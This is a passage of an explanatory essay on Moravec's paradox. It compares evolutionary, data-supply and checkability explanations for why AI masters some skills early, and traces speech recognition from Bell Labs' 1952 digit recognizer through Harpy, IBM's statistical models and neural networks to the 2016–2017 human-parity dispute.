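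Erdil also offers a reason why people misjudge difficulty. People differ little in traits that evolution has selected for heavily. Nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but he thinks genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People call a skill hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, so they rank chess above language, and language above muscle control. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. He suggests using the gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, as one sign of how early machines will master a skill, with a wider gap pointing to earlier mastery.

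Readers of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether physical skills really vary so little. One commenter mentioned Olympic gymnasts, whom hardly anyone could match however much they practiced. Another replied that gymnastics, unlike walking and running, is not an ancient skill. An average 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times the record, but would lose to the best chess players even with 4.5 times as long to think. This comparison shows little, because a walker would also lose every race against the record holder, and nobody can say whether running or chess varies more without a common scale for the two.

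Erdil's predictions follow from these ideas together with the supply of training data. Among the work that he expected machines to take over relatively early were:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering, for which sites such as GitHub provide abundant data
- novels, music and digital art
- substantial parts of senior management, though he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them

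Erdil expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it requires perception and dexterity. Working in person does not by itself protect a job from automation. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but Erdil thinks their jobs require little complex movement. By the same criteria, loading a dishwasher would be hard to automate, like plumbing.

### Data, and answers that a computer can check

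The availability of data can explain much the same order of difficulty without evolution. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, code and ordinary prose for their own purposes, and AI developers can copy it. Nobody had a comparable reason to record the forces on their fingertips while washing up, so developers of household robots have to collect most of that data themselves.

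Another advantage of mathematics and programming is that a computer can often check the answers. If a model solves 1% of its attempts at a set of difficult problems, a thousand attempts produce about ten correct solutions. A proof checker or a set of software tests picks them out, and further training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like them. A robot that succeeds in 1% of its attempts to clear a kitchen table would also need about a thousand attempts to succeed ten times. At five minutes each, those attempts take 83 hours, and somebody has to put the dirty dishes back every time and judge whether the table is clear.

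Some intellectual work is hard to check. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives law as an example in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn each result immediately, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately and accurately which are good.

Simulation could make practice easier for robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec imagined a robot that would cook beef Stroganoff many times in a simulated kitchen before touching the real one. But he noted that the simulator would need a vast amount of knowledge about things the robot could not see directly, such as the force needed to turn a tap. The shortage of data about touch therefore limits simulation as well.

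The two explanations are compatible, and Erdil uses both. Evolution may explain why a child needs so little practice to handle a cup, while the supply of data shows where a machine can succeed without the child's advantages. But they have different implications for household robots. If data is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly once companies collect enough of it. If the brain's algorithms are far better than a robot's, robots may need much more data than a person does, and improvement may stall when the recordings run out. Figure's robots did far better in unfamiliar homes after pretraining on recordings of human activity, which suggests that a lack of data had been a large part of the problem. Their remaining failures could come from too little data or from worse algorithms.

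### Transcription as a test case

Research mathematics and housework do little to separate the explanations, because they all give the same order. Transcription is more informative:

| Explanation | Research mathematics | Transcription | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the skill | New, so early | Old hearing and newer language, so in between | Mostly old, so late |
| Variation between people | Large, so early | Small for everyday speech, so late | Small, so late |
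| Data and checking | Checkable answers, so early | Plentiful recordings of common accents, so early | Scarce data and slow checking, so late |

Moravec's 1998 paper groups speech recognition with vision as a field that advanced when researchers got faster computers. His example is Sphinx II, a 1992 Carnegie Mellon program that had a vocabulary of several thousand words and ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. But it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech that thousands of volunteers had recorded, so its success is evidence that data was important too.

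Erdil regards fluent chatbots as unsurprising because language is a recent skill. Transcription also requires hearing, which is far older than speech. A transcriber uses hearing to pick one voice out of a noisy room, and language and knowledge of the world to choose between "rode" and "rowed". If evolutionary age determined difficulty, picking out the voice should be harder for a machine than choosing the verb.

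Variation between people is a worse predictor for speech recognition. Nearly every adult with normal hearing can follow everyday conversation in their native language, and people differ much less in this ability than in mathematics. By Erdil's reasoning, AI should therefore learn to transcribe everyday speech late, as with walking. But good automatic transcripts of clear speech arrived long before AI could do research mathematics. Erdil calls variation only one signal among many, and abundant recordings seem to have outweighed it here.

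Two kinds of recording would better separate the age explanation from the data explanation. One is a speaker of a rare dialect in a quiet room. The speech is easy to hear, but the machine has had few examples to learn from, so frequent errors would point to a lack of data. The other is a common accent in heavy noise. Engineers can make as many examples of this as they like by mixing noise into clean, transcribed recordings. If machines still did much worse than people after such training, a shortage of recordings could hardly be the reason, and the ear and brain would probably have a better method.

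The evidence on accents partly supports the explanation based on training data. In Beaver's account, the commercial services that did badly with non-native speakers were handling accents that are less common in training recordings. But human listeners also find some of these accents difficult, so a fair test would compare the services' error rates with people's on the same recordings.

### Narayanan's case against the paradox

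Some critics doubt that there is a paradox to explain. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the idea a myth in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), five years before *Mind Children* appeared. He traced it to a split between engineers, who thought in terms of continuous quantities and worked on recognizing speech, printed characters and images, and computer scientists, who thought in terms of symbols and worked on games, puzzles and theorems. The computer scientists considered recognition shallow compared with their own problems, and Newell believed that the myth grew up in reaction to this. Each group had chosen tasks that suited its methods, so the contrast between the tasks may partly reflect who worked on them.

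Narayanan's essay, from January 2026, is the fullest critique. He says that nobody has ever tested the paradox. To do so, one would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and see whether the ratings run in opposite directions. The difficulty is in choosing the sample. Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
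| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices or hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts, building a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star to collect its energy) |

Researchers talk about soccer because people can play it and machines cannot yet, and about web search because it makes people much more productive. Programmers solve thousands of other tasks, such as measuring brightness, without attracting attention. Few serious researchers work on tasks that seem hopeless, and for NP-complete problems they usually settle for approximate versions.

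This selection can produce an apparent paradox where none exists. If each of the four groups contains 1,000 tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. But if researchers discuss 90 tasks from each of the two interesting groups and only 10 from each of the others, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.8. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), a notice of the essay, describes the paradox as more a statement of technologists' values than of fact. An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes a milder claim, that human and machine difficulty differ without being opposites.

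Narayanan's argument works well against Pinker's slogan but less well against Moravec's narrower comparison, because his groups do not separate reasoning from perception and movement. Tic-tac-toe requires reasoning and judging brightness requires perception, yet both are easy for people and computers. Predicting stock prices is hard mainly because the necessary information is missing, and building a Dyson sphere is hard because nobody has the materials. A fair test of Moravec's claim would compare intellectual and physical tasks that people find similarly difficult, though someone would still have to decide how much weight to give tasks as different as doing chores and proving theorems.

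The table also describes a single moment. Recognizing objects in photographs was once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, dramatically improved performance. Narayanan notes that researchers had largely worked out the scientific ideas by the 1980s, but progress had to wait until people used graphics processors for AI. Object recognition soon became much easier for machines, even though seeing is among our oldest skills.

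Narayanan's explanation of the delay fits Moravec's other argument, that progress in machine perception depended on faster computers. Moravec was less accurate about the method, and in 1991 he listed neural networks among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

Narayanan also rejects the paradox's claim that reasoning is easy for computers. He argues that it was easy only in closed domains, where somebody can state all the rules. Moravec had praised 1970s programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs failed quickly on real problems, and IBM's Watson later did well in narrow demonstrations but disappointed elsewhere. Narayanan concludes that reasoning was never easy, because open-ended problems require common sense, which believers in the paradox class as hard for machines.

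Moravec had conceded some of this. *Ripples and Puddles* says that reasoning programs are just as shallow as robot programs but look better because people do the same tasks awkwardly. It also predicts that reasoning programs will continue to lack comprehensive verbal common sense. Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense from text, which Moravec's plan to build intelligence up from perception did not rely on.

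### After AI's results in research mathematics

Narayanan wrote that AI could not yet reason well enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research, and that superhuman AI reasoning was a myth. Later in 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so superhuman reasoning is no longer a myth in that field.

Mathematics is a much less closed domain than chess, although one could save the distinction between closed and open domains by calling both closed, since the rules of proof are fixed. A chess program can list every legal move, but nobody can give a mathematician a list of the definitions and intermediate results that a new proof will need. Mathematics does resemble chess in that a computer can check the result. Narayanan's suggestion that a lack of checkable answers limits reasoning therefore holds up better than his claim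 that reasoning works only in narrow domains.

AI has done original mathematics without having a body, which also counts against an idea that Narayanan shares with Moravec. Moravec believed that reasoning is effective only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it, and Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that anyone can learn without that foundation. AI learned from the writing of people with bodies, so it may have picked up some of the foundation indirectly, but it evidently did not first need physical skills such as clearing a table.

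Erdil's December 2024 prediction that the abstract parts of mathematics would be among the early tasks for AI has held up well. Anyone reasoning from the availability of data and checkable answers would have predicted the same, so mathematics cannot show which explanation is right. Law would be a better test. Legal reasoning is recent in evolutionary terms, lawyers vary widely in ability, and there is plenty of legal text, but no program can reliably mark a legal argument. If AI becomes as good at law as at mathematics without such a program, checkable answers matter less than they now seem to.

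Narayanan thinks the paradox gives false comfort, because people infer from the difficulty of robotics that progress must be slow. This warning does not depend on his view of reasoning. In 2010 the same inference would have seemed just as safe for recognizing objects in photographs, but it would have been proved wrong within about three years. He expects society to have time to adapt even after a breakthrough, because companies take years to deploy new technology. Waymo, for example, began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. That delay affects when people will have robots in their homes, but it is little help in predicting when a laboratory will build one that can do the housework.

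## Speech recognition from 1952 to the deep learning era

In 1952, Bell Labs engineers built a circuit that recognized the ten spoken digits. It split the sound into two frequency bands at 900 cycles per second and estimated the strongest frequency in each by counting how often the sound wave crossed zero. It then compared the two measurements with a stored pattern for each digit. The circuit needed readjusting for each new speaker. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Biddulph, Balashek and Davis, 1952) reported that it got 97 to 99% of digits right for a single speaker. At those rates, it would get a seven-digit telephone number right 81 to 93% of the time. *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021) gives a lower accuracy of 90% and mentions a six-foot rack of supporting electronics.

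Other laboratories built similar machines over the next fifteen years. In 1961 the engineer William Dersch demonstrated Shoebox, which typed out spoken digits and arithmetic commands and made an adding machine carry them out, according to IBM's *Speech recognition*. But a machine that compares whole words with stored patterns needs a new pattern for every word. It also has to detect where each word begins, which is hard because people run their words together in ordinary speech. *Machine recognition of human language*, a survey from the 1960s, found that researchers had only recently begun serious work on the structure of language and had hardly touched meaning. When Pierce wrote his sceptical letter in 1969, speech recognizers still mostly handled one word at a time.

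### The ARPA programme and Harpy

Two years later ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (later DARPA), began a programme to supply the knowledge of language that Pierce had found missing. A study group under Allen Newell recommended that recognizers draw on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. An experiment by the speech scientists Dennis Klatt and Kenneth Stevens supported this approach. Experts tried to read sentences from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in speech over time. They got about a quarter of the sounds wrong using the pictures alone, even though they only had to describe each sound partially. When they could also use vocabulary, grammar and meaning, they identified 96% of the words.

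The programme had five years and $15 million, according to EBSCO's *Speech Recognition Machines Master One Thousand Words*. Newell's group also set numerical targets, which was a bold thing to do when, as Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, recalls, hardly anyone had experience with connected speech. The machines were to understand many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, after slight tuning to each. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce a comparison of the targets with the results of September 1976:

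| | Target | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Test sentences | – | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Average number of words the grammar allows next | – | 33 | 33 or 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% | 9% or 26% | 56% | 76% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | About 300 | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

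Harpy and Hearsay-II came from Carnegie Mellon, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and the last system from System Development Corporation. Hearsay-II has two results because its developers tried it with two grammars. In the tests, Hearsay-II was counted as understanding a sentence if it produced the same database query as it would have from a perfect transcript.

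Hearsay-II came closest to what Newell's group had in mind. Separate programs for syllables, words, grammar and so on wrote their guesses to a shared data structure called the blackboard, where other programs could extend them or find evidence against them. If the speaker might have said "tell" or "till", then "Bob", then "rings" or "brings", the blackboard could hold all four combinations, including "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings".

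Harpy did most of its work before anyone spoke:

1. The developers wrote a grammar that covered every sentence a user could say. A toy version allows "please help me", "please help us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something", which makes six sentences.
2. A program turned the grammar into a network of words, then replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations and adjusted the sounds where two words meet. For the 1,011-word task this took 13 hours of computing and produced 15,000 nodes, each labelled with one kind of sound.
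3. When someone spoke, Harpy divided the recording into segments and worked from left to right, scoring how well each path through the network matched the segments so far.
4. After each segment, it dropped every path that scored much worse than the best one. Because of this method, called beam search, it typically had to examine only about 3% of the nodes.

Where the sound was ambiguous, more paths scored close to the best, so Harpy kept more of them and slowed down. Erman and colleagues believe keeping more paths is one reason Harpy beat Hearsay-II. Its search needed so little computation that it could keep doubtful paths for longer, and it seldom discarded the right one. Harpy also had better rules for the joins between words, and its developers could tune it more because test runs took less computation.

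Harpy clearly met the targets, and Reddy notes that few five-year predictions in AI had come true on time and within budget. The evidence for Hearsay-II was much weaker. Its 9% error rate comes from two misunderstood sentences out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 29%. The same calculation gives about 2% to 9% for Harpy.

But Harpy could recognize only sentences that its grammar allowed. If a user said anything else, the best it could return was the nearest permitted sentence. The test was like trying a robot in a kitchen that its developers had furnished. The restrictions also affected Harpy's errors. It got 3% of words wrong, so if the errors had been independent, about 81% of seven-word sentences would have been perfect. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary, gives 91%, probably because a wrong turn in the network changes several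 words at once.

Harpy's grammar helped much less on strings of digits, because any digit can follow any other. Harpy got 2% of the digits wrong, although it had only ten words to choose from. With templates not tuned to the speaker, the error rate was 7%, and over the telephone it rose to as much as 11%.

Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, thought the ARPA task was too easy. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he objects to measuring difficulty by the average number of permitted next words. Suppose a grammar allows only one word at nine points out of ten, but 321 words at the tenth. The average is 33, even though there is usually only one possible word. Jelinek's group preferred perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the task just as uncertain. In this example, the perplexity is 321^(1/10), or about 1.8, if all the permitted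 words are equally likely.

Jelinek puts the perplexity of the ARPA grammar at 2, compared with 7 for IBM's first test grammar. However, his sample sentences are about warships, while Harpy's task was retrieving documents, so he may have been remembering a different grammar.

### How IBM replaced grammar with statistics

IBM started its own speech recognition research in 1972. According to Jelinek, the company worried that computers would one day be fast enough for everybody, and somebody suggested working on speech recognition because it would use a great deal of computing.

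Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses on information theory, and they treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. A speaker chooses a sequence of words W, and the voice, the room and the microphone turn it into a sound A. The recognizer has to work backwards to the most probable words, Ŵ:

Ŵ = argmax P(W | A) = argmax P(A | W) × P(W)

Here "argmax" means the W for which the expression is largest. The second form follows from Bayes' rule, because P(A) is the same for every candidate. This is the rule used earlier to choose "fifteen" over "fifty" milligrams in the doctor's dictation, now applied to all possible sentences. The second form is useful because engineers can estimate its two factors separately, using transcribed recordings for P(A | W), the acoustic model, and only text for P(W), the language model.

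IBM used hidden Markov models for the acoustic model. The recognizer first reduces the recording to a string of symbols from an alphabet of 200, one for every hundredth of a second. Each word is a chain of states, in the simplest case one per speech sound, so "beach" has the states "b", "ee" and "ch". At each time step the model produces a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and then either stays in that state or moves to the next. If the chance of staying in "ee" is 0.9, the vowel lasts a tenth of a second on average, but the model also allows for a speaker who draws it out. The states are called hidden because the recording contains only the symbols. P(A | W) is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways the states could have produced the recording.

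Training starts with rough guesses for these probabilities. The program uses them to estimate which stretches of the transcribed recordings belong to which states, recalculates the probabilities from the result, and repeats, so nobody has to mark by hand where each sound begins and ends.

The language model was more difficult. The linguist Stan Petrick promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did. IBM turned to trigrams, sequences of three words, and estimated the probability of each word from the two before it:

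P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) ≈ C(w₁, w₂, w₃) / C(w₁, w₂)

C is the number of times a sequence occurs in a large body of text. If "a nice" occurs 1,000 times and "a nice beach" twice, then "beach" has a probability of 0.002 after "a nice". But a vocabulary of 5,000 words has 125 billion possible trigrams, and nearly all of them are missing from any body of text. A count of zero would give a sentence containing that trigram a probability of zero, however clearly somebody said it. IBM therefore took a weighted average of the trigram estimate, an estimate based on the previous word alone, and the overall frequency of the word.

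A standard joke among speech researchers shows how the two models work together. Said quickly, "recognize speech" sounds like "wreck a nice beach". Suppose that the speaker has just said "a new way to", and that the recording happens to fit the beach five times better. With invented but reasonable probabilities, the calculation is:

| | "recognize speech" | "wreck a nice beach" |
|---|---|---|
| First word, after "way to" | recognize: 0.001 | wreck: 0.0001 |
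| Second word | speech, after "to recognize": 0.02 | a, after "to wreck": 0.2 |
| Third word | – | nice, after "wreck a": 0.005 |
| Fourth word | – | beach, after "a nice": 0.002 |
| Language model, P(W) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Acoustic model, P(A \| W), relative | 1 | 5 |
| Product | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

"Recognize speech" wins by 20,000 to 1, based only on counts of which words follow which. The program has no information about what speech or a beach is.

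A trigram model would do worse with "Last January we rode across Lake Inari". It predicts "Inari" from "across Lake" alone, so the name is equally probable after "rode" and "rowed" and cannot affect the choice between them. "Rowed across Lake" is probably more common in print than "rode across Lake", and if so, the model would give the wrong verb the higher probability.

Linguists objected to Markov models of language because they knew that no such model could represent the grammar of a natural language. AI researchers doubted that anything so simple could replace the higher levels of knowledge in Newell's report. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) reply that the model is an approximation, not a description of what language really is. IBM's own team did not much like trigrams either. Jelinek writes that they were "sure" a grammatical approach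 would be better, and they paid for a large collection of parsed sentences to learn a grammar from. But adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not improve the predictions. In *Statistical Methods*, Ney (2009) listed the small contribution of phonetics and linguistics among the lessons of thirty years of speech recognition.

Phonetics still played a small part in these recognizers. It supplied the basic units, the speech sounds used to spell out each word in their dictionaries, and most of the rest came from data. IBM improved its models by letting each sound depend on its neighbours. With about 50 sounds, there are 125,000 possible combinations of a sound and its two neighbours, too many to estimate, so the team used statistical methods to group similar ones.

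Statistics alone did not win the ARPA programme either. Reddy's figures show that Dragon, a statistical system that James and Janet Baker built at Carnegie Mellon, ran slowly and got 51% of sentences wrong over a variety of tasks. This suggests that it was not the best of the ARPA recognizers, although Jelinek says it clearly was. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, explains that Harpy used a network like Dragon's but left out the probabilities of moving between states. Like the statistical systems, Harpy put off decisions until it had compared whole paths, whereas Hearsay-II had to decide earlier.

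### From dictation to telephone conversations

The early statistical recognizers demanded a lot from their users. Tangora, which Jelinek's team had running in roughly real time by 1984, had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, needed training for each speaker and required a pause after every word. Developers removed these restrictions one by one. In 1987 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, at Carnegie Mellon, combined Dragon's hidden Markov models with Harpy's beam search and recognized continuous speech without prior training on the speaker. According to Huang and colleagues, the key was to train on more speech from many more people. In 1997 the Bakers' company released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for home computers that took 15 years to develop. Spicer reports that it could handle 100 words a minute, though it still needed training on each user's voice.

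A consumer product that could take dictation on almost any subject arrived 21 years after Harpy's success with 1,011 words. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the progress to statistical learning, supported by faster computers and more data. By 2014 developers were using thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text.

Researchers needed common tests to compare their recognizers fairly. When the US government resumed funding speech research in 1984, the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST) began to score different laboratories' systems with the same vocabularies and measures. The tests became harder as the recognizers improved. Huang and colleagues chart the results from 1988, beginning with sentences read aloud from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, then 5,000 and 20,000, and going on to news broadcasts and telephone conversations.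 The best error rate in each year shows little steady improvement overall, because error rates start high again with each new kind of speech.

Telephone conversations were much harder to recognize than text read aloud. In the mid-1990s the best recognizers had word error rates below 10% on newspaper sentences read aloud, while a 1995 IBM system got 43% of the words wrong on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers. People in conversation drop syllables, interrupt each other and abandon sentences halfway. They also rarely write their conversations down, so there was little suitable text for training a language model.

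By 2004 IBM had reduced the error rate on telephone conversations to 15.2%, which won that year's DARPA evaluation. After that, progress slowed for several years, with researchers mainly refining and combining methods they already had. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. On average the error rate fell by 11% a year between 1995 and 2004 but by only 6% a year between 2004 and 2015, and most of the later improvement came after 2010. (The test recordings differed, so these rates are approximate.)

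The remaining errors were presumably harder to remove, but the research effort had also changed. DARPA's funding for speech research declined in the late 1990s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. A new DARPA programme supported work on telephone speech from 2002 but ended in 2005, just as progress slowed.

### Neural networks and end-to-end training

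Around 2009, Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto began using neural networks with many layers to recognize speech sounds, and Microsoft researchers soon applied the method to telephone conversations. They changed only one part of the recognizer. In the older systems, each state of a hidden Markov model had a set of bell curves describing the frequencies typical of that state. The neural network instead took in about a tenth of a second of sound and estimated the probability of each of several thousand states. Dividing by how common each state is gives the quantity that the old formula needs:

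P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

The rest of the recognizer, including the language model and the search, could stay as it was. Researchers had tried a similar combination around 1990, but with smaller networks and much slower computers.

In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton and colleagues (2012) compared a neural network with the older acoustic model on Switchboard. When both used 309 hours of recordings, the older model had a word error rate of 23.6% and the neural network 16.1%. The older model needed about 2,000 hours to reach 17.1%, so the neural network did better with less than a sixth of the data. This matters for the dispute over why robots lag behind, because it shows that how much data a machine needs depends partly on how well it learns.

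These hybrid recognizers still needed a pronunciation dictionary, hidden Markov models and a separate language model. In end-to-end training, one network learns to turn sound into text directly from pairs of recordings and transcripts. The difficulty is that a transcript doesn't say when each letter was spoken. One solution is to have the network output a letter or a blank for every short slice of sound, after which a program merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "cc–aaa–t" becomes "cat". Training increases the total probability of all the outputs that reduce to the correct transcript. Another solution is to produce the text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the recording and on all the text so far:

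P(W | A) = P(w₁ | A) × P(w₂ | w₁, A) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, A) × …

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, works in this second way on 30-second stretches of audio. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts from the internet. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* had argued that nobody could label enough audio for every accent. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by using transcripts that other people had already made, though many were imperfect.

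The variety of the recordings seems to have mattered as much as their number. Whisper was about as accurate on audiobooks as a network trained specifically on them, but it made about 55% fewer errors on other collections of speech. Because the second method trains the network to continue a text plausibly, Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody spoke, especially during silences.

### Transcribers built from general models

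Whisper learned its English only from transcripts, which are a small fraction of the text available to a large language model. Developers have since combined speech recognition with large language models. An audio network converts the recording into the same kind of numerical vectors that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the transcript. Mistral's Voxtral (2025) works this way, and OpenAI's transcription models of the same year are based on GPT-4o, a general model that accepts speech as well as text. Alibaba based Qwen3-ASR, released in January 2026, on a general model that also takes images and video.

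A transcriber of this type can use the whole sentence about Lake Inari when it chooses the verb, and it has learned from a great deal of text about Finland in winter. If a user supplies a meeting agenda, it can also use that to get the names right. It is much closer than a trigram model to the knowledgeable listener Pierce described.

By then, however, narrow programs such as Dragon NaturallySpeaking and Whisper could already recognize most ordinary speech, so Pierce's prediction was wrong about speech of that kind.

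It is less clear whether the remaining improvements require general models. In mid-2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which contains a language model, averaged a 5.63% word error rate on a public leaderboard of English tests. Parakeet, an NVIDIA transcriber with about a quarter as many parameters and no large language model, averaged 6.05%. The language model can therefore account for at most a modest gain on those recordings, and some of that gain may come from differences in size or training data. Sentences that depend on knowledge of the world are rare, so better performance on them would barely change the average. A better test would consist entirely of such sentences.

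Cost also complicates the inference. A company that has already spent heavily on a general model can add speech recognition to it fairly cheaply. Hall similarly expected a coffee-making robot to use general learning because hand-programming would cost too much. The best transcribers may therefore all end up being general models, even if a determined developer could do as well with a narrow one.

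## Machines against human transcribers

In the mid-1990s the best speech recognizers often made more than ten times as many errors as people. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reached this estimate by collecting results from scattered studies. They covered everything from spoken digits to telephone conversations:

| Recordings | Machine errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
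| Strings of digits (share of strings with an error) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Queries to a naval database | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news read aloud, good microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| Business news read aloud, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Business news with car noise at a tenth of the speech's power | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |

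Each machine figure comes from whichever recognizer did best on that material, and no single recognizer could have achieved them all. Some of the human figures also overstate how well a single listener does. In the microphone tests, Lippmann used the majority vote of three listeners, which got 0.5% of words wrong overall, while individual listeners got 1.9% wrong.

Listeners who heard nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" got only 2% of the randomly chosen words wrong. A recognizer with a similar vocabulary, and no grammar to narrow down the next word, got 17% wrong. So a large part of the human advantage in the 1990s came from hearing the sounds better, not from the knowledge Pierce thought a recognizer would need.

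Context mattered more in conversation. In an older experiment that Lippmann describes, listeners misheard about 45% of words in 0.3-second fragments, but only 5% in two-second ones. In two seconds, a listener can get used to a voice and catch a few neighbouring words, but can rarely learn what the conversation is about.

The human error rate also depends on who is listening. When American and British listeners transcribed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, they got 2.6% of the words wrong, while Dutch listeners got 7.4% wrong. Three recognizers averaged 12.6%. A machine with a 5% error rate would have been more accurate than the Dutch listeners but less accurate than the native speakers.

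### The dispute over human parity

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its recognizer had reached human parity on telephone conversations. The usual figure for the human error rate on Switchboard, the collection of calls between strangers, was still Lippmann's 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, found that this figure rested on a "personal communication", so they measured the rate again, both on Switchboard and on CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

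A transcription company was already transcribing dozens of hours of recordings for Microsoft every week. One week Microsoft added the test calls without telling the transcribers. One person wrote each transcript from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. Like the machine, they heard short segments with one side of the conversation at a time.

IBM's researchers doubted the result and measured human performance themselves in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). At their request, the transcription company Appen chose three people with good records to each transcribe all the calls, and a fourth to correct the transcripts. The first pass took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio, and the corrections took almost two more.

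| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's machine | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after correction | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's other two transcribers, after correction | 5.2% and 5.6% | 7.6% and 7.8% |
| IBM's machine | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was about 20 words in 21,400. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) confirmed that the differences on both collections were too small to be statistically significant. Microsoft matched the transcribers only by combining many neural networks. The individual systems had error rates of 6.4 to 7.7% on Switchboard, all worse than the transcribers' 5.9%.

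IBM's baseline is also biased, because its researchers picked the best transcriber after seeing the scores. The choice matters on Switchboard, where the machine's 5.5% error rate falls between those of the best and worst of the three transcribers. Later in 2017 Microsoft reduced its machine's rate to 5.1%, the same as that of IBM's best transcriber. On CallHome, where Saon and colleagues called parity "a distant dream", the choice doesn't change the conclusion, because even the worst of the corrected transcripts had far fewer errors than IBM's machine.

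### Why the human error rate moved

The human error rate on CallHome fell from 11.3% in Microsoft's test to 6.8% in IBM's, mostly because IBM's transcribers had more time and better conditions. Microsoft's transcribers left out many short words, perhaps because they were working quickly or preferred to omit words they were unsure of. They dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber. Each group's ten most common omissions add up to 444 words for Microsoft and 135 for IBM. That difference alone accounts for 1.4 percentage points, about a third of the gap between the two error rates.

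Stolcke and Droppo reported that IBM's transcribers could also listen to the whole conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. They noted that one could lower the human error rate further by hiring more transcribers or letting them confer, and asked where to stop. The right baseline depends on the purpose. A company that wants to replace its usual transcription service can use Microsoft's. IBM's is more suitable for judging whether a machine is near-perfect, and a committee of careful transcribers would be better still.

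The reference transcripts, which researchers treat as correct when they count errors, contain mistakes too. Some disagreements with them are trivial. For example, the CallHome reference spells a name "bentsy", and IBM's best transcriber was marked wrong ten times for writing "benji". In other places the speech is so slurred that nobody can be sure what the speaker said.

If mistakes are rare and independent, the measured error rate is roughly the sum of two true ones:

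measured rate ≈ transcriber's errors + reference's errors

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes many of these recordings, found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words in similar calls, compared with 9.6% for quick transcription. If two careful transcribers are equally good, each is wrong about 2% of the time, so even a perfect transcript would have a measured error rate of about 2% against a reference of that quality. Measured error rates therefore understate the relative difference between two good transcribers. If the reference has 2% errors, a person 1% and a machine 2%, the machine makes twice as many mistakes as the person, but their measured error rates are 4% and 3%.

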